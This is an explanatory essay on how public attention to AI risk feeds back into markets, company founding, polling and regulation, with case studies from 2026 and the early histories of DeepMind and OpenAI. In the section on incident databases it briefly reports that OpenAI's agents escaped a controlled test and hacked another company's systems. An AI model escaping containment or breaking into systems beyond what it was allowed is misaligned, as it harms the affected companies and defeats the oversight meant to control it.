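# How Public Attention to AI Risk Feeds Back into Funding, Hiring and Regulation

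## What reflexivity is and how a feedback works

Reflexivity is a relation in which beliefs about a situation change the situation, which then changes the beliefs. Public attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) works this way. People read that AI may wipe out jobs, help criminals break into banks or, at the extreme, escape human control for good, and some respond by selling shares, giving money, changing employers, drafting laws or starting companies. These responses affect how AI develops, and because they are also news, they draw more attention to the subject. Attention sometimes restrains AI's development and sometimes speeds it up.

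A small case from early 2026 has most of the parts of a feedback. On Sunday 22 February, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an online essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks on their own) have taken over much white-collar work. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the memo the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen 38% and unemployment has reached 10.2%. The essay's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

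On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay might have contributed to the fall, which he found remarkable because the essay contained no new facts. The fall then gave journalists a reason to write about the essay. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) presented it as a possible cause of the week's dip, and by Thursday the trading firm Citadel Securities had issued a long rebuttal, which also became news.

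### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic description of this mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He started from a remark by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He illustrated it with an invented bank.

In 1932, the Last National Bank is financially sound. One Wednesday its president, Cartwright Millingville, notices two dozen factory workers queueing at the tellers' windows, although their employers do not usually pay them until Saturday. A false rumour is going round that the bank is insolvent. A bank lends out much of the money that people deposit, so it cannot repay everyone on the same day, however good its loans are. The queue itself therefore gives depositors a reason to worry. People who see it join it, presumably including some who doubt the rumour but do not want to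 be last in line if others believe it. By the end of Thursday, the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, is a belief that is false at the start and prompts behaviour that makes it true. In his example, a rumour that a bank would collapse led depositors to withdraw the money it needed to stay open. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on its orbit. After the bank closed, whoever spread the rumour could cite the closure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

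Merton's main subject was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of the unions took the jobs that employers offered during strikes, and the unionists then cited this as an observed fact. Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers.

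A forecast can also change behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote but did not pursue the idea. It is now usually called a self-defeating forecast. If a warning about a flaw in banking software leads every bank to repair it, no attack comes, and whoever gave the warning may look like an alarmist.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset, which he could stipulate in his parable of a bank. With AI, nobody can check whether a forecast starts out false, so it is more useful to define a self-fulfilling forecast as one that comes true because people act on it, whether or not it was false at the start.

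Merton did not think such loops were inevitable. In the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 US banks a year suspended operations. In the twelve years after the federal government began to insure deposits and Congress passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Some of the drop may have occurred because the weakest banks had already closed. Still, depositors whose money is safe have no reason to rush to withdraw it, so a rumour about their bank is much less likely to cause a run.

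### Soros's theory and its critics

The hedge fund manager George Soros built a general theory from similar ideas and called it reflexivity, a word that philosophers and sociologists already used. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) bases the theory on two propositions: people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, and their imperfect views influence the situation because people act on them.

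In this account, thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, so the world affects the mind. The manipulative function is to change the world to the thinker's advantage, so the mind affects the world. ("Manipulative" here means only that the thinker intends to have an effect.) Someone who says that it is raining can check by looking out of the window, because saying so does not bring on rain. But saying "I love you" affects the other person, whose reply may change the speaker's feelings and therefore whether the statement is true. When both functions operate at once, the thinker's understanding and the situation change each other, so the thinker has no independent fact to check against.

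John Cassidy, reviewing a book by Soros for The New York Review of Books in 2008, gave an example from the stock market. Investors come to believe, wrongly, that a company's growth is about to double, and they bid its shares up to twice what its profits justify. The company uses these expensive shares to buy a rival whose shares are cheap. Its reported earnings per share jump, although neither business has improved. The growth that investors expected now appears in the accounts, so the price rises again. Soros made money from conglomerates that did this in the late 1960s, and sold his shares when they had to pursue ever larger targets to keep it going.

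Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings people's views and the actual situation closer together, from positive feedback, which drives them apart. He argues that positive feedback cannot last forever, because people's views eventually get so far from reality that they have to notice. Press accounts of the Citrini essay called its spiral of layoffs and falling spending a "negative feedback loop", meaning a harmful one. Soros and engineers would call it positive feedback, because the spiral reinforces itself.

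Many economists have been unimpressed. Skidelsky (2001), in *The World on a String*, complained that Soros announces familiar ideas as great discoveries of his own. The complaint has substance. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists several writers who rediscovered or renamed Merton's idea, among them the philosopher Karl Popper, who taught Soros and called it the "Oedipus effect". Soros names Merton, Popper and the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes as forerunners, and he grants that critics who find his claims obvious are right "up to a point". But he argues that economists had built their theories as if the obvious thing did not happen. He gave a sharper reply in the book that Cassidy reviewed, where he said that everyone knows biased views move prices, but his theory's central claim is that prices can then change the company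 earnings and credit conditions they are supposed to reflect.

That answers the charge of triviality better than it answers Guala (2013), who argued in *Reflexivity and equilibria* that standard economic theory can already describe such loops. A bank, for example, has two stable outcomes, one where nobody runs and one where everybody does, and theorists have simple models of such situations and of people copying one another. Guala sees the obstacle as a lack of information, because neither participants nor theorists can always tell where the tipping point is.

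Testing the theory is a bigger problem. Popper held that a scientific theory must expose itself to refutation. A theory in which beliefs and events influence but do not determine each other can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Soros admits that his interpretation of markets is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, and adds that the orthodox one is too. He offers his trading record instead, as a long series of conjectures that the market could refute. But Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Reflections on Soros* that a failed conjecture does not show a trader which of several assumptions was wrong. A good trader may also be mistaken about the reasons for his success. Soros himself says that his method worked in public markets and failed in private equity.

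*Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (Beinhocker, 2013) is sympathetic to Soros but more hopeful about evidence. It points to regularities in economies, such as the distribution of incomes, that are stable enough to test even if they will not last forever. A modest version of the theory is enough for AI risk. One can ask whether a particular warning changed what investors or legislators did, and separately whether their actions changed how much people talked about AI. The answer to either question could be no.

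### Danger, attention, concern and action

Phrases like "rising AI risk" can refer to four things that change separately. Danger is how likely AI is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, whatever people think about it. Attention is how much people search for, write about or discuss the subject, whatever their opinion of it. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. Action is what people do about AI risk, such as selling shares or voting for a bill.

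The Citrini essay contained no new facts, so it gave nobody a reason to think the danger had grown, but attention to the danger still rose within days. Technologists and economists had already been arguing about these scenarios out of public view, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), and the arguments now reached a larger audience. Some of the new attention was dismissive. Citadel Securities responded that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and that if firms rushed to automate, the price of computing power would rise until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. A count of articles about AI and unemployment would include reports of that rebuttal as well as the warning it disputed.

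It is harder to judge people's concern from such an episode. Fortune (2026) quoted Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, who thinks that people now judge the economy by the sensational material on their phones. Perhaps they do, but someone can also read ten alarming articles and be no more worried than before. Expert opinion did not follow the excitement. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported a poll that asked economists whether an AI productivity boom would reduce the stock market value of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

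People can also act without being concerned, and many worried people do nothing. An investor who finds the scenario absurd may sell because they expect others to sell, just as a depositor who doubts that a bank is in trouble may withdraw their money because they expect others to.

Action is also the only one of the four that can change the danger directly. Banks that repair their software make an attack less harmful. An investor who takes a warning about powerful AI as a sign that AI will be profitable and buys shares in a developer may make the warning more justified.

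### When one event causes both the attention and the response

When newspapers write a great deal about an AI danger and officials act on it in the same week, often a single event both raised attention and directly prompted the response. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the coverage moved the officials.

On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just announced. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the officials wanted to be sure that banks knew of the risks and were taking precautions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) warned that the model's ability to find and exploit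 software flaws put all companies at risk. A chart would show news coverage and official action rising together that month. But officials who knew what the model could do had reason to call the meeting even without press coverage. Press attention may have added urgency, and the timing alone cannot show whether it did.

What governments and companies do can also draw attention to AI risk, which completes the feedback loop. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) builds measures of AI risk from financial news. The peaks in these measures come mainly from coverage of US executive orders, state laws, firms' voluntary safety commitments and the passage of the European Union's AI Act. So researchers who find attention and legislation moving together cannot assume that attention came first.

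The market fall of 23 February is hard to attribute to a single cause. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) attributed it partly to trade policy. President Trump had raised global tariffs to 15%, and the European Parliament had paused ratification of its trade deal with the United States, which could push down the whole market regardless of AI. IBM lost 13.1% after Anthropic launched new coding tools. The launch was a common cause of attention and selling, since new tools both get people talking about AI and give investors a reason to sell IBM. That leaves mostly the 7.2% fall in American Express as a possible effect of the essay, and the evidence for that link is a news service's interpretation of one day's trading. Although the essay appeared in the same week as a tariff shock, it was in one respect a good natural experiment. It contained no new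 facts, so any reaction it caused must have come from attention alone.

### A minimal model

A line of arithmetic shows why the strength of the feedback matters so much. Let s be the attention that events alone produce in each period, and let g, the feedback strength, be the share of this period's attention that returns as new attention in the next period through people's reactions. Then

attention next period = s + g × attention now.

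When attention has settled, next period's level equals this period's. Call that level A. Then A = s + gA, so A = s/(1 − g). If s = 10 and g = 0.8, events produce 10 units of attention, which lead to 8 more in the next period, then 6.4, then 5.1, and so on. Together with the original 10, these add up to 50, which is also the value of s/(1 − g).

The numbers below are an illustration, with s = 10 throughout and attention starting from zero. They are not estimates of anything.

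| Feedback strength g | Attention in the first five periods | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | about 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5, 33.6 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4, 41.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | none |

A negative g means that reactions reduce attention, as when people get bored, officials reassure them, or somebody fixes the problem. Events are the same in every row, and the danger behind them is assumed to be the same, yet the settled reading is fifteen times as high with g = 0.9 as with g = −0.5.

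Changes over time are as hard to interpret as levels. A rise in attention from 50 to 100 might mean that events have doubled, with s going from 10 to 20 while g stays at 0.8, or equally that events have not changed and g has risen from 0.8 to 0.9. A small change in g matters more when g is already high. With s at 10, raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the settled level from 20 to about 22, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the level from 100 to 200. Attention also takes longer to settle when feedback is strong. It covers half the remaining distance to its settled level in one period when g = 0.5, but takes between six and seven periods to do so when g = 0.9, so it can keep rising long after events have levelled off.

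When g reaches 1, attention never settles. All of this period's attention returns in the next and events add another 10, so the total rises by 10 each period. Above 1, the rise accelerates. Neither can continue for long, because people have limited time to read and talk about anything, so g must eventually fall. This corresponds in the model to Soros's point that positive feedback ends. Deposit insurance lowered g for bank runs. A rumour may still start, but few withdrawals follow, so others have little to react to.

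The model leaves out two things that probably matter. First, it holds g fixed, which makes it a simple feedback system like a thermostat. Beinhocker would not call that reflexive, because participants in a reflexive system revise their own rules. Investors who sold in February because of an imaginary memo may ignore the next one, or may sell faster. Second, the model assumes that attention does not change the danger. If each unit of attention also leads people to do things that change next period's events by h, the settled level becomes s/(1 − g − h), and only the sum of g and h can be estimated from a record of attention alone. The same curve could therefore come from attention generating more attention or from attention making AI more dangerous.

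In practice, g is a total over several groups that respond in different ways. Founders respond to warnings by starting AI companies, and investors by buying or selling shares in them. Donors pay for AI safety work, meaning research, evaluation and advocacy to prevent serious harm from AI. Workers choose employers or put pressure on the ones they have, lawmakers hold hearings and write bills, and rival companies and governments decide whether to slow down or race. Some of these responses may generate a good deal of new attention, and others may reduce it. If companies contributed 0.6 and lawmakers −0.4 (both invented numbers), the total would be 0.2, and an observer who saw only the total would miss two strong opposing effects.

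## How attention to AI risk is measured

Feedback calculations treat attention as a single number that nobody can observe directly, so researchers count things that should rise and fall with it, such as searches, newspaper articles, social media posts and reported accidents. What they choose to count matters because other people use the counts. Economists use an AI Uncertainty Index to study investment, political scientists use tweets to study Congress, and some researchers have proposed ranking AI risks by how much press coverage they get.

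### Searches

Google Trends is the easiest indicator to use and one of the easiest to misread. Google takes a sample of searches and calculates a term's share of all searches in a region for each day, week or month. It then sets the highest share in the chosen period to 100 and scales the others to match. The result doesn't show how many searches were made or how many people made them. *Google Trends Analysis of AI, Sports and More in the United States* (Canback, 2026) compares AI with sports, Taylor Swift and YouTube, and notes that the scale shows only relative position.

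Google Trends scales a term's share of all searches so that its highest point in the chosen period is 100. If "AI risk" reaches 100 in June and its share is four times as high in September, the June figure drops to 25, so data downloaded in July and in October would show different figures for the same week in June. The figure can also fall while searches for the term hold steady, because an election or a World Cup has raised the total number of searches. And since Google draws samples, the figures for a rare phrase can differ from one download to the next.

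Search data also don't show why people search. Someone who types "AI risk" may be frightened, writing a school essay or filling in a compliance form. A user of the forum LessWrong asked, in *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike*, why searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. One suggestion was that the European Commission had opened a consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems on 6 June, which would mean the searches came from companies and officials reading up on the law. But the searches rose the day before the consultation opened and stayed high after its six weeks should have ended. The abrupt rise and fall looks more like automated searching, or a change in how Google compiles the data, than sudden public worry, though this is also a guess.

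Tracking a broad search term can miss shifts in attention between kinds of AI risk. The AI-seismograph project ranks ten kinds by search interest every quarter. *Which types of AI risks will see a growth in global attention*, a Manifold page for betting on the mid-2026 ranking, listed only three for which interest had grown in the previous ranking: disinformation, loss of privacy and existential risk.

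### Counting newspaper articles

To build a newspaper index, researchers choose newspapers and keywords and count the matching articles each month. They divide each count by the total number of articles those newspapers published that month, since a paper that prints more will mention most topics more often. Then they rescale the shares to make months easy to compare. They can set the average to 100 or standardise, which means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the months usually vary).

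The table follows an invented newspaper for four months.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching articles | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| All articles | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Share | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Index (average = 100) | 77 | 92 | 92 | 138 |
| Standardised | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Index with one more keyword | 95 | 95 | 105 | 105 |
| Index with one more outlet from April | 63 | 75 | 75 | 188 |

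The count rises every month, but the March increase disappears when the count is divided by the total number of articles, because the newspaper published more that month. That share is 50% higher in April than in March.

Adding the keyword "deepfake" picks up 8, 6, 10 and 2 articles that the first search missed. March and April are then level, and the April surge disappears. Standardising makes this worse, because it turns a share that only moves between 1.8% and 2.0% into readings of −1, −1, +1 and +1, which look like a sharp jump in March.

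Or suppose the researchers keep the original keywords, but their database adds a technology site in April. The site publishes 1,000 articles a month and has always covered AI risk in 4.2% of them. The index rises by a factor of two and a half from March to April, although the site's coverage has not changed.

Real keyword searches also make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello built the Geopolitical Risk Index by counting articles that contain certain combinations of words about war, terrorism and international tension. The keywords flagged 3.3% of articles, and 21% of those were false matches. Of the articles the keywords didn't flag, 2.6% were relevant. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) calculates from these rates that about 5.1% of all articles were relevant (3.3 × 0.79 + 96.7 × 0.026), which means the keywords missed about half of the relevant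 articles.

A language model can tell a war from a "war on inflation", so Iacoviello and Tong have one score each article from 0 to 1 based on its headline and first 2,000 characters. They add up each day's scores, divide by the number of articles published that day and set the average for 1985–2019 to 100. This method is less transparent than a list of keywords, which anyone can inspect, because nobody can fully explain why a model gave an article 0.4. An index of AI risk also has to deal with changing vocabulary. A list of keywords from 2022 would miss many later articles about "rogue agents", and it would miss more over time.

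### The AI anxiety index

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure the tone of coverage as well as its volume. They collected headlines about AI from ten newspapers in five countries, one national and one regional paper in each, for the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They had to restrict the search to capital letters, because "ai" is a French verb, and remove headlines in which "bard" meant Shakespeare rather than Google's chatbot. That left 1,682 of the 1,956 headlines.

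Sanguinetti and Palomo then scored each headline on nine features. A headline counts as more anxious if, for example, AI is the grammatical agent, the verb describes something a human would do, the text refers to the future or to uncertainty, or it names few specific people and places. They used principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few, to reduce the nine features to three scores. They then added the scores and rescaled the total from 0 to 10.

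The features were not very consistent with one another. McDonald's omega, a standard test of whether several items measure the same thing, was 0.587 even after Sanguinetti and Palomo dropped five weaker features. Researchers usually look for about 0.7. The index also mostly measures style, so a headline like "Will AI soon replace you?" would score high, while a precise report of a fatal accident in a named town could score low. Sanguinetti and Palomo did not ask readers how they felt, and they list audience perception among the subjects for further study.

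The number of headlines rose from 273 before the launch to 1,409 after it, while the anxiety index rose by only 10.59%. The index fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute the regional rise to newsrooms that took up a fashionable subject without much experience of it.

Part of the 61% rise in the regional papers' average anxiety score probably came from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. The group's rise was larger than the rise at the San Francisco Chronicle (50%), La Voz de Galicia (59%), the Münchner Merkur (19%) or the Manchester Evening News (16%), and the fifth paper, Ouest France, published few headlines. The published counts imply that La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, supplied roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and about a third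 afterwards. That shift would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its tone.

Headlines are also written to attract clicks. A column in the Telugu-language newspaper Sakshi (2026) cites a study of more than 12,000 headline experiments at the website Upworthy, in which each additional negative word raised clicks by about 2.3%. If editors learn this, headlines can become gloomier without any change in the news or in what journalists believe.

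### Social media posts

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to a Sakshi columnist, the thread had 100 million views within 24 hours. That number is hard to compare with anything else, because a view means only that a post appeared on a screen, one person can account for several views, and the platform's software determines who is shown the post.

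Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been saying much the same for years, so the content of the warning cannot explain the number. When Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, many people treated it as a gaffe or a marketing ploy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given 10–20% and Elon Musk up to 20%. Post counts record these bursts of attention faster than newspapers do, and include mockery as well as alarm.

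People who post on social media are not a representative sample of the public, and their tone also differs from that of the press. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a Latin American index in which 42% of AI coverage by digital news outlets was optimistic and 13% pessimistic, compared with 23% optimistic and 31% pessimistic on social media.

### Incident databases

Counting accidents seems to measure the danger more directly. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news stories, of harm or near-harm involving AI. Members of the public submit the reports, and editors group those about the same event under one numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated incidents monitor, which uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and hazards and group those about the same event.

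Both therefore count events that journalists chose to write about. Suppose AI causes 200 harmful events every month, and the press reports one in ten of them in spring and one in five in autumn because editors have become interested in the subject. The database would show 20 incidents a month in spring and 40 in autumn, even though the number of harmful events had not changed. Journalists could then write about the apparent doubling, so that press attention feeds back into itself.

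The databases also miss incidents that nobody notices or admits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. If OpenAI had failed to find out, or had kept quiet, the databases would have had no news story to count. Late submissions cause a smaller error. People keep adding old incidents for months, so the most recent period tends to look safer than it was.

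### What the autumn 2026 polls asked

Pollsters ask a sample of people a fixed question and weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population. This measures concern much more directly than counting articles does, but the result depends heavily on the question.

Four polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans whether AI might endanger or destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University published the results of one in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (2026) gave its sample size. Public First ran another for Politico, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* and Blaze Media reported in *Poll* (2026). Reuters reported the third in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The fourth was for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH reported its findings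 on AI in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and Ipsos (2026) published its dates and sample.

| Poll | Interviews | Broad answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 37% call the risk significant or destruction almost certain |
| Quinnipiac | late September, 1,202 adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% are very concerned |
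| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September to 5 October, 3,526 registered voters | 62% think AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | – |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | – | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |

Reputable polls can support the claim that 73% of Americans fear for human survival or that 33% do. Most of the gap comes from how strong an answer must be to count. In the three polls that recorded strong answers, between 33% and 38% of respondents gave one, which is close for questions worded so differently. Public First asked the same question in the United States and five other countries, and the Ukrainian news site IrtaFax (2026) reported that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each saw at least a moderate risk.

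Poll results also depend on whether people can easily give no opinion. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought its impact was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Three weeks later, in the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, probably because the question gave them little room not to.

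Poll results on the speed of AI development vary similarly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 8 October that, in a poll with the research centre NORC, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and another 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, so 77% wanted one or the other. By comparison, 55% in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought a slowdown would be a good thing, and 48% in the Public First poll wanted a pause.

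CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

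### Attention and concern moving separately

Reuters and Ipsos have asked about AI's danger to humanity several times, so their polls show whether concern follows attention. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, 58% of adults feared that it could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed, according to GovTech. Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults for that poll from 13 to 18 August, according to its *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The 62% from October 2026 covers only registered voters, so it isn't directly comparable with the 58%. Among voters, Reuters found roughly the same share in August 2025.

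Attention to AI risk rose and fell sharply between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, experts signed open letters and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls that warning the most successful effort of its kind at capturing attention, but found little strong evidence that such efforts had raised public interest in regulating AI. By March 2026 the talk had died down, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". Coxon's thread appeared six months later, followed by calls for a slowdown from the heads of the largest AI companies. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about those calls. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact had risen only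 from 36% in August to 39%, a change that sampling error alone could produce in polls of that size.

The flat 62% would best be compared with a monthly series of searches or articles from August 2025 to October 2026. The closest substitute is a poll question in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, which asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. So the share who saw AI as a political priority tripled while belief in the danger to humanity stayed flat. The comparison is rough, because people may pick AI because of data centres or jobs, and some of the rise came before September. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted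 more regulation rose by six points, to 66%.

The line may be flat for several reasons. Reuters asked whether AI *could* endanger humankind, so people who agreed in 2025 would give the same answer in 2026 even if they had become more worried. The warnings may mostly have reached people who already believed them. Or they may have persuaded some people and put off others, particularly after President Trump called them a hoax. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Answers to another question did change between the same two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The share of voters who opposed letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%.

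Concern can also rise when there is little public discussion of extinction. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Respondents were also much more likely than a year earlier to think that AI would reduce job opportunities. Quinnipiac University found that 45% thought they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 47% the year before. In late September, after the most intense month of warnings in years, 53% expected more harm than good.

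## How warnings about AI helped found AI companies

By the time pollsters asked about AI risk in autumn 2026, most people had at least heard of it. In 2010, when DeepMind's founders were looking for money, too few people were discussing it to show up in search counts or newspaper indexes. But some of the people who heard the early warnings were rich or ambitious, and several of them responded by starting or funding AI companies.

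On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had been warning for years that such a machine could kill everyone. In the post, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable discussion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

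Altman may have been trolling, as Digital Wala India's unsigned article *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggested. According to the article, he also wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. His claims about the two companies can still be compared with other records.

### DeepMind and its first investors

The claim about DeepMind has the strongest support. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, describes the early years. In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis was trying to start an AGI company with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, but few investors cared about AI after half a century of disappointing results. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and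 became DeepMind's first major backer.

Thiel had also been an early funder of Yudkowsky's research institute, as a hostile review of Yudkowsky's book in the New Statesman (2025) noted. Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, knew people around Yudkowsky and took his co-founder Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Mallaby told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis had first met at a lecture on safety.

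The evidence suggests that fear of AI was not what moved Thiel to invest. Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and stopped investing by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky's main contribution was probably to gather people who took AGI seriously, which let Hassabis meet Thiel. Hassabis might have reached Thiel anyway, since he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to use chess to win Thiel's interest.

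Fear did motivate the next famous investor, Elon Musk. About two years later, Hassabis had lunch with Musk at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow the colonists there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

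Musk then boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and both reviews of Mallaby's book treat this as one reason Google became interested. Metz and colleagues give a different reason, that Page saw DeepMind's software playing Atari games. Google offered $650 million for DeepMind and bought it in 2014. If Musk's boast contributed to the sale, a warning about AI helped Google acquire DeepMind, and Google soon became the company Musk feared most.

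### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much smarter than people might escape human control. Elon Musk recommended it to his followers that summer. The book may have increased his worry about AI but cannot have started it, since that worry had already led him to invest in DeepMind.

The best evidence about OpenAI's founding comes from emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could prevent the development of AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming regardless, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested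 a "Manhattan Project for AI", run through a non-profit, with pay like a start-up's. A month later he sent a plan that made safety "a first-class requirement" and gave control of the technology to five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it on 24 June.

Musk had already accepted Altman's plan before the quarrel with Page that begins OpenAI's story in the New York Times history. At Musk's birthday party that July, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The quarrel probably hardened Musk's attitude. On 14 August Musk hosted the first meeting of the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google, and OpenAI launched in December. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him.

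Musk's later messages are consistent with the first ones. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear of Hassabis, but that the company structure Musk was demanding would let Musk become the dictator instead. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

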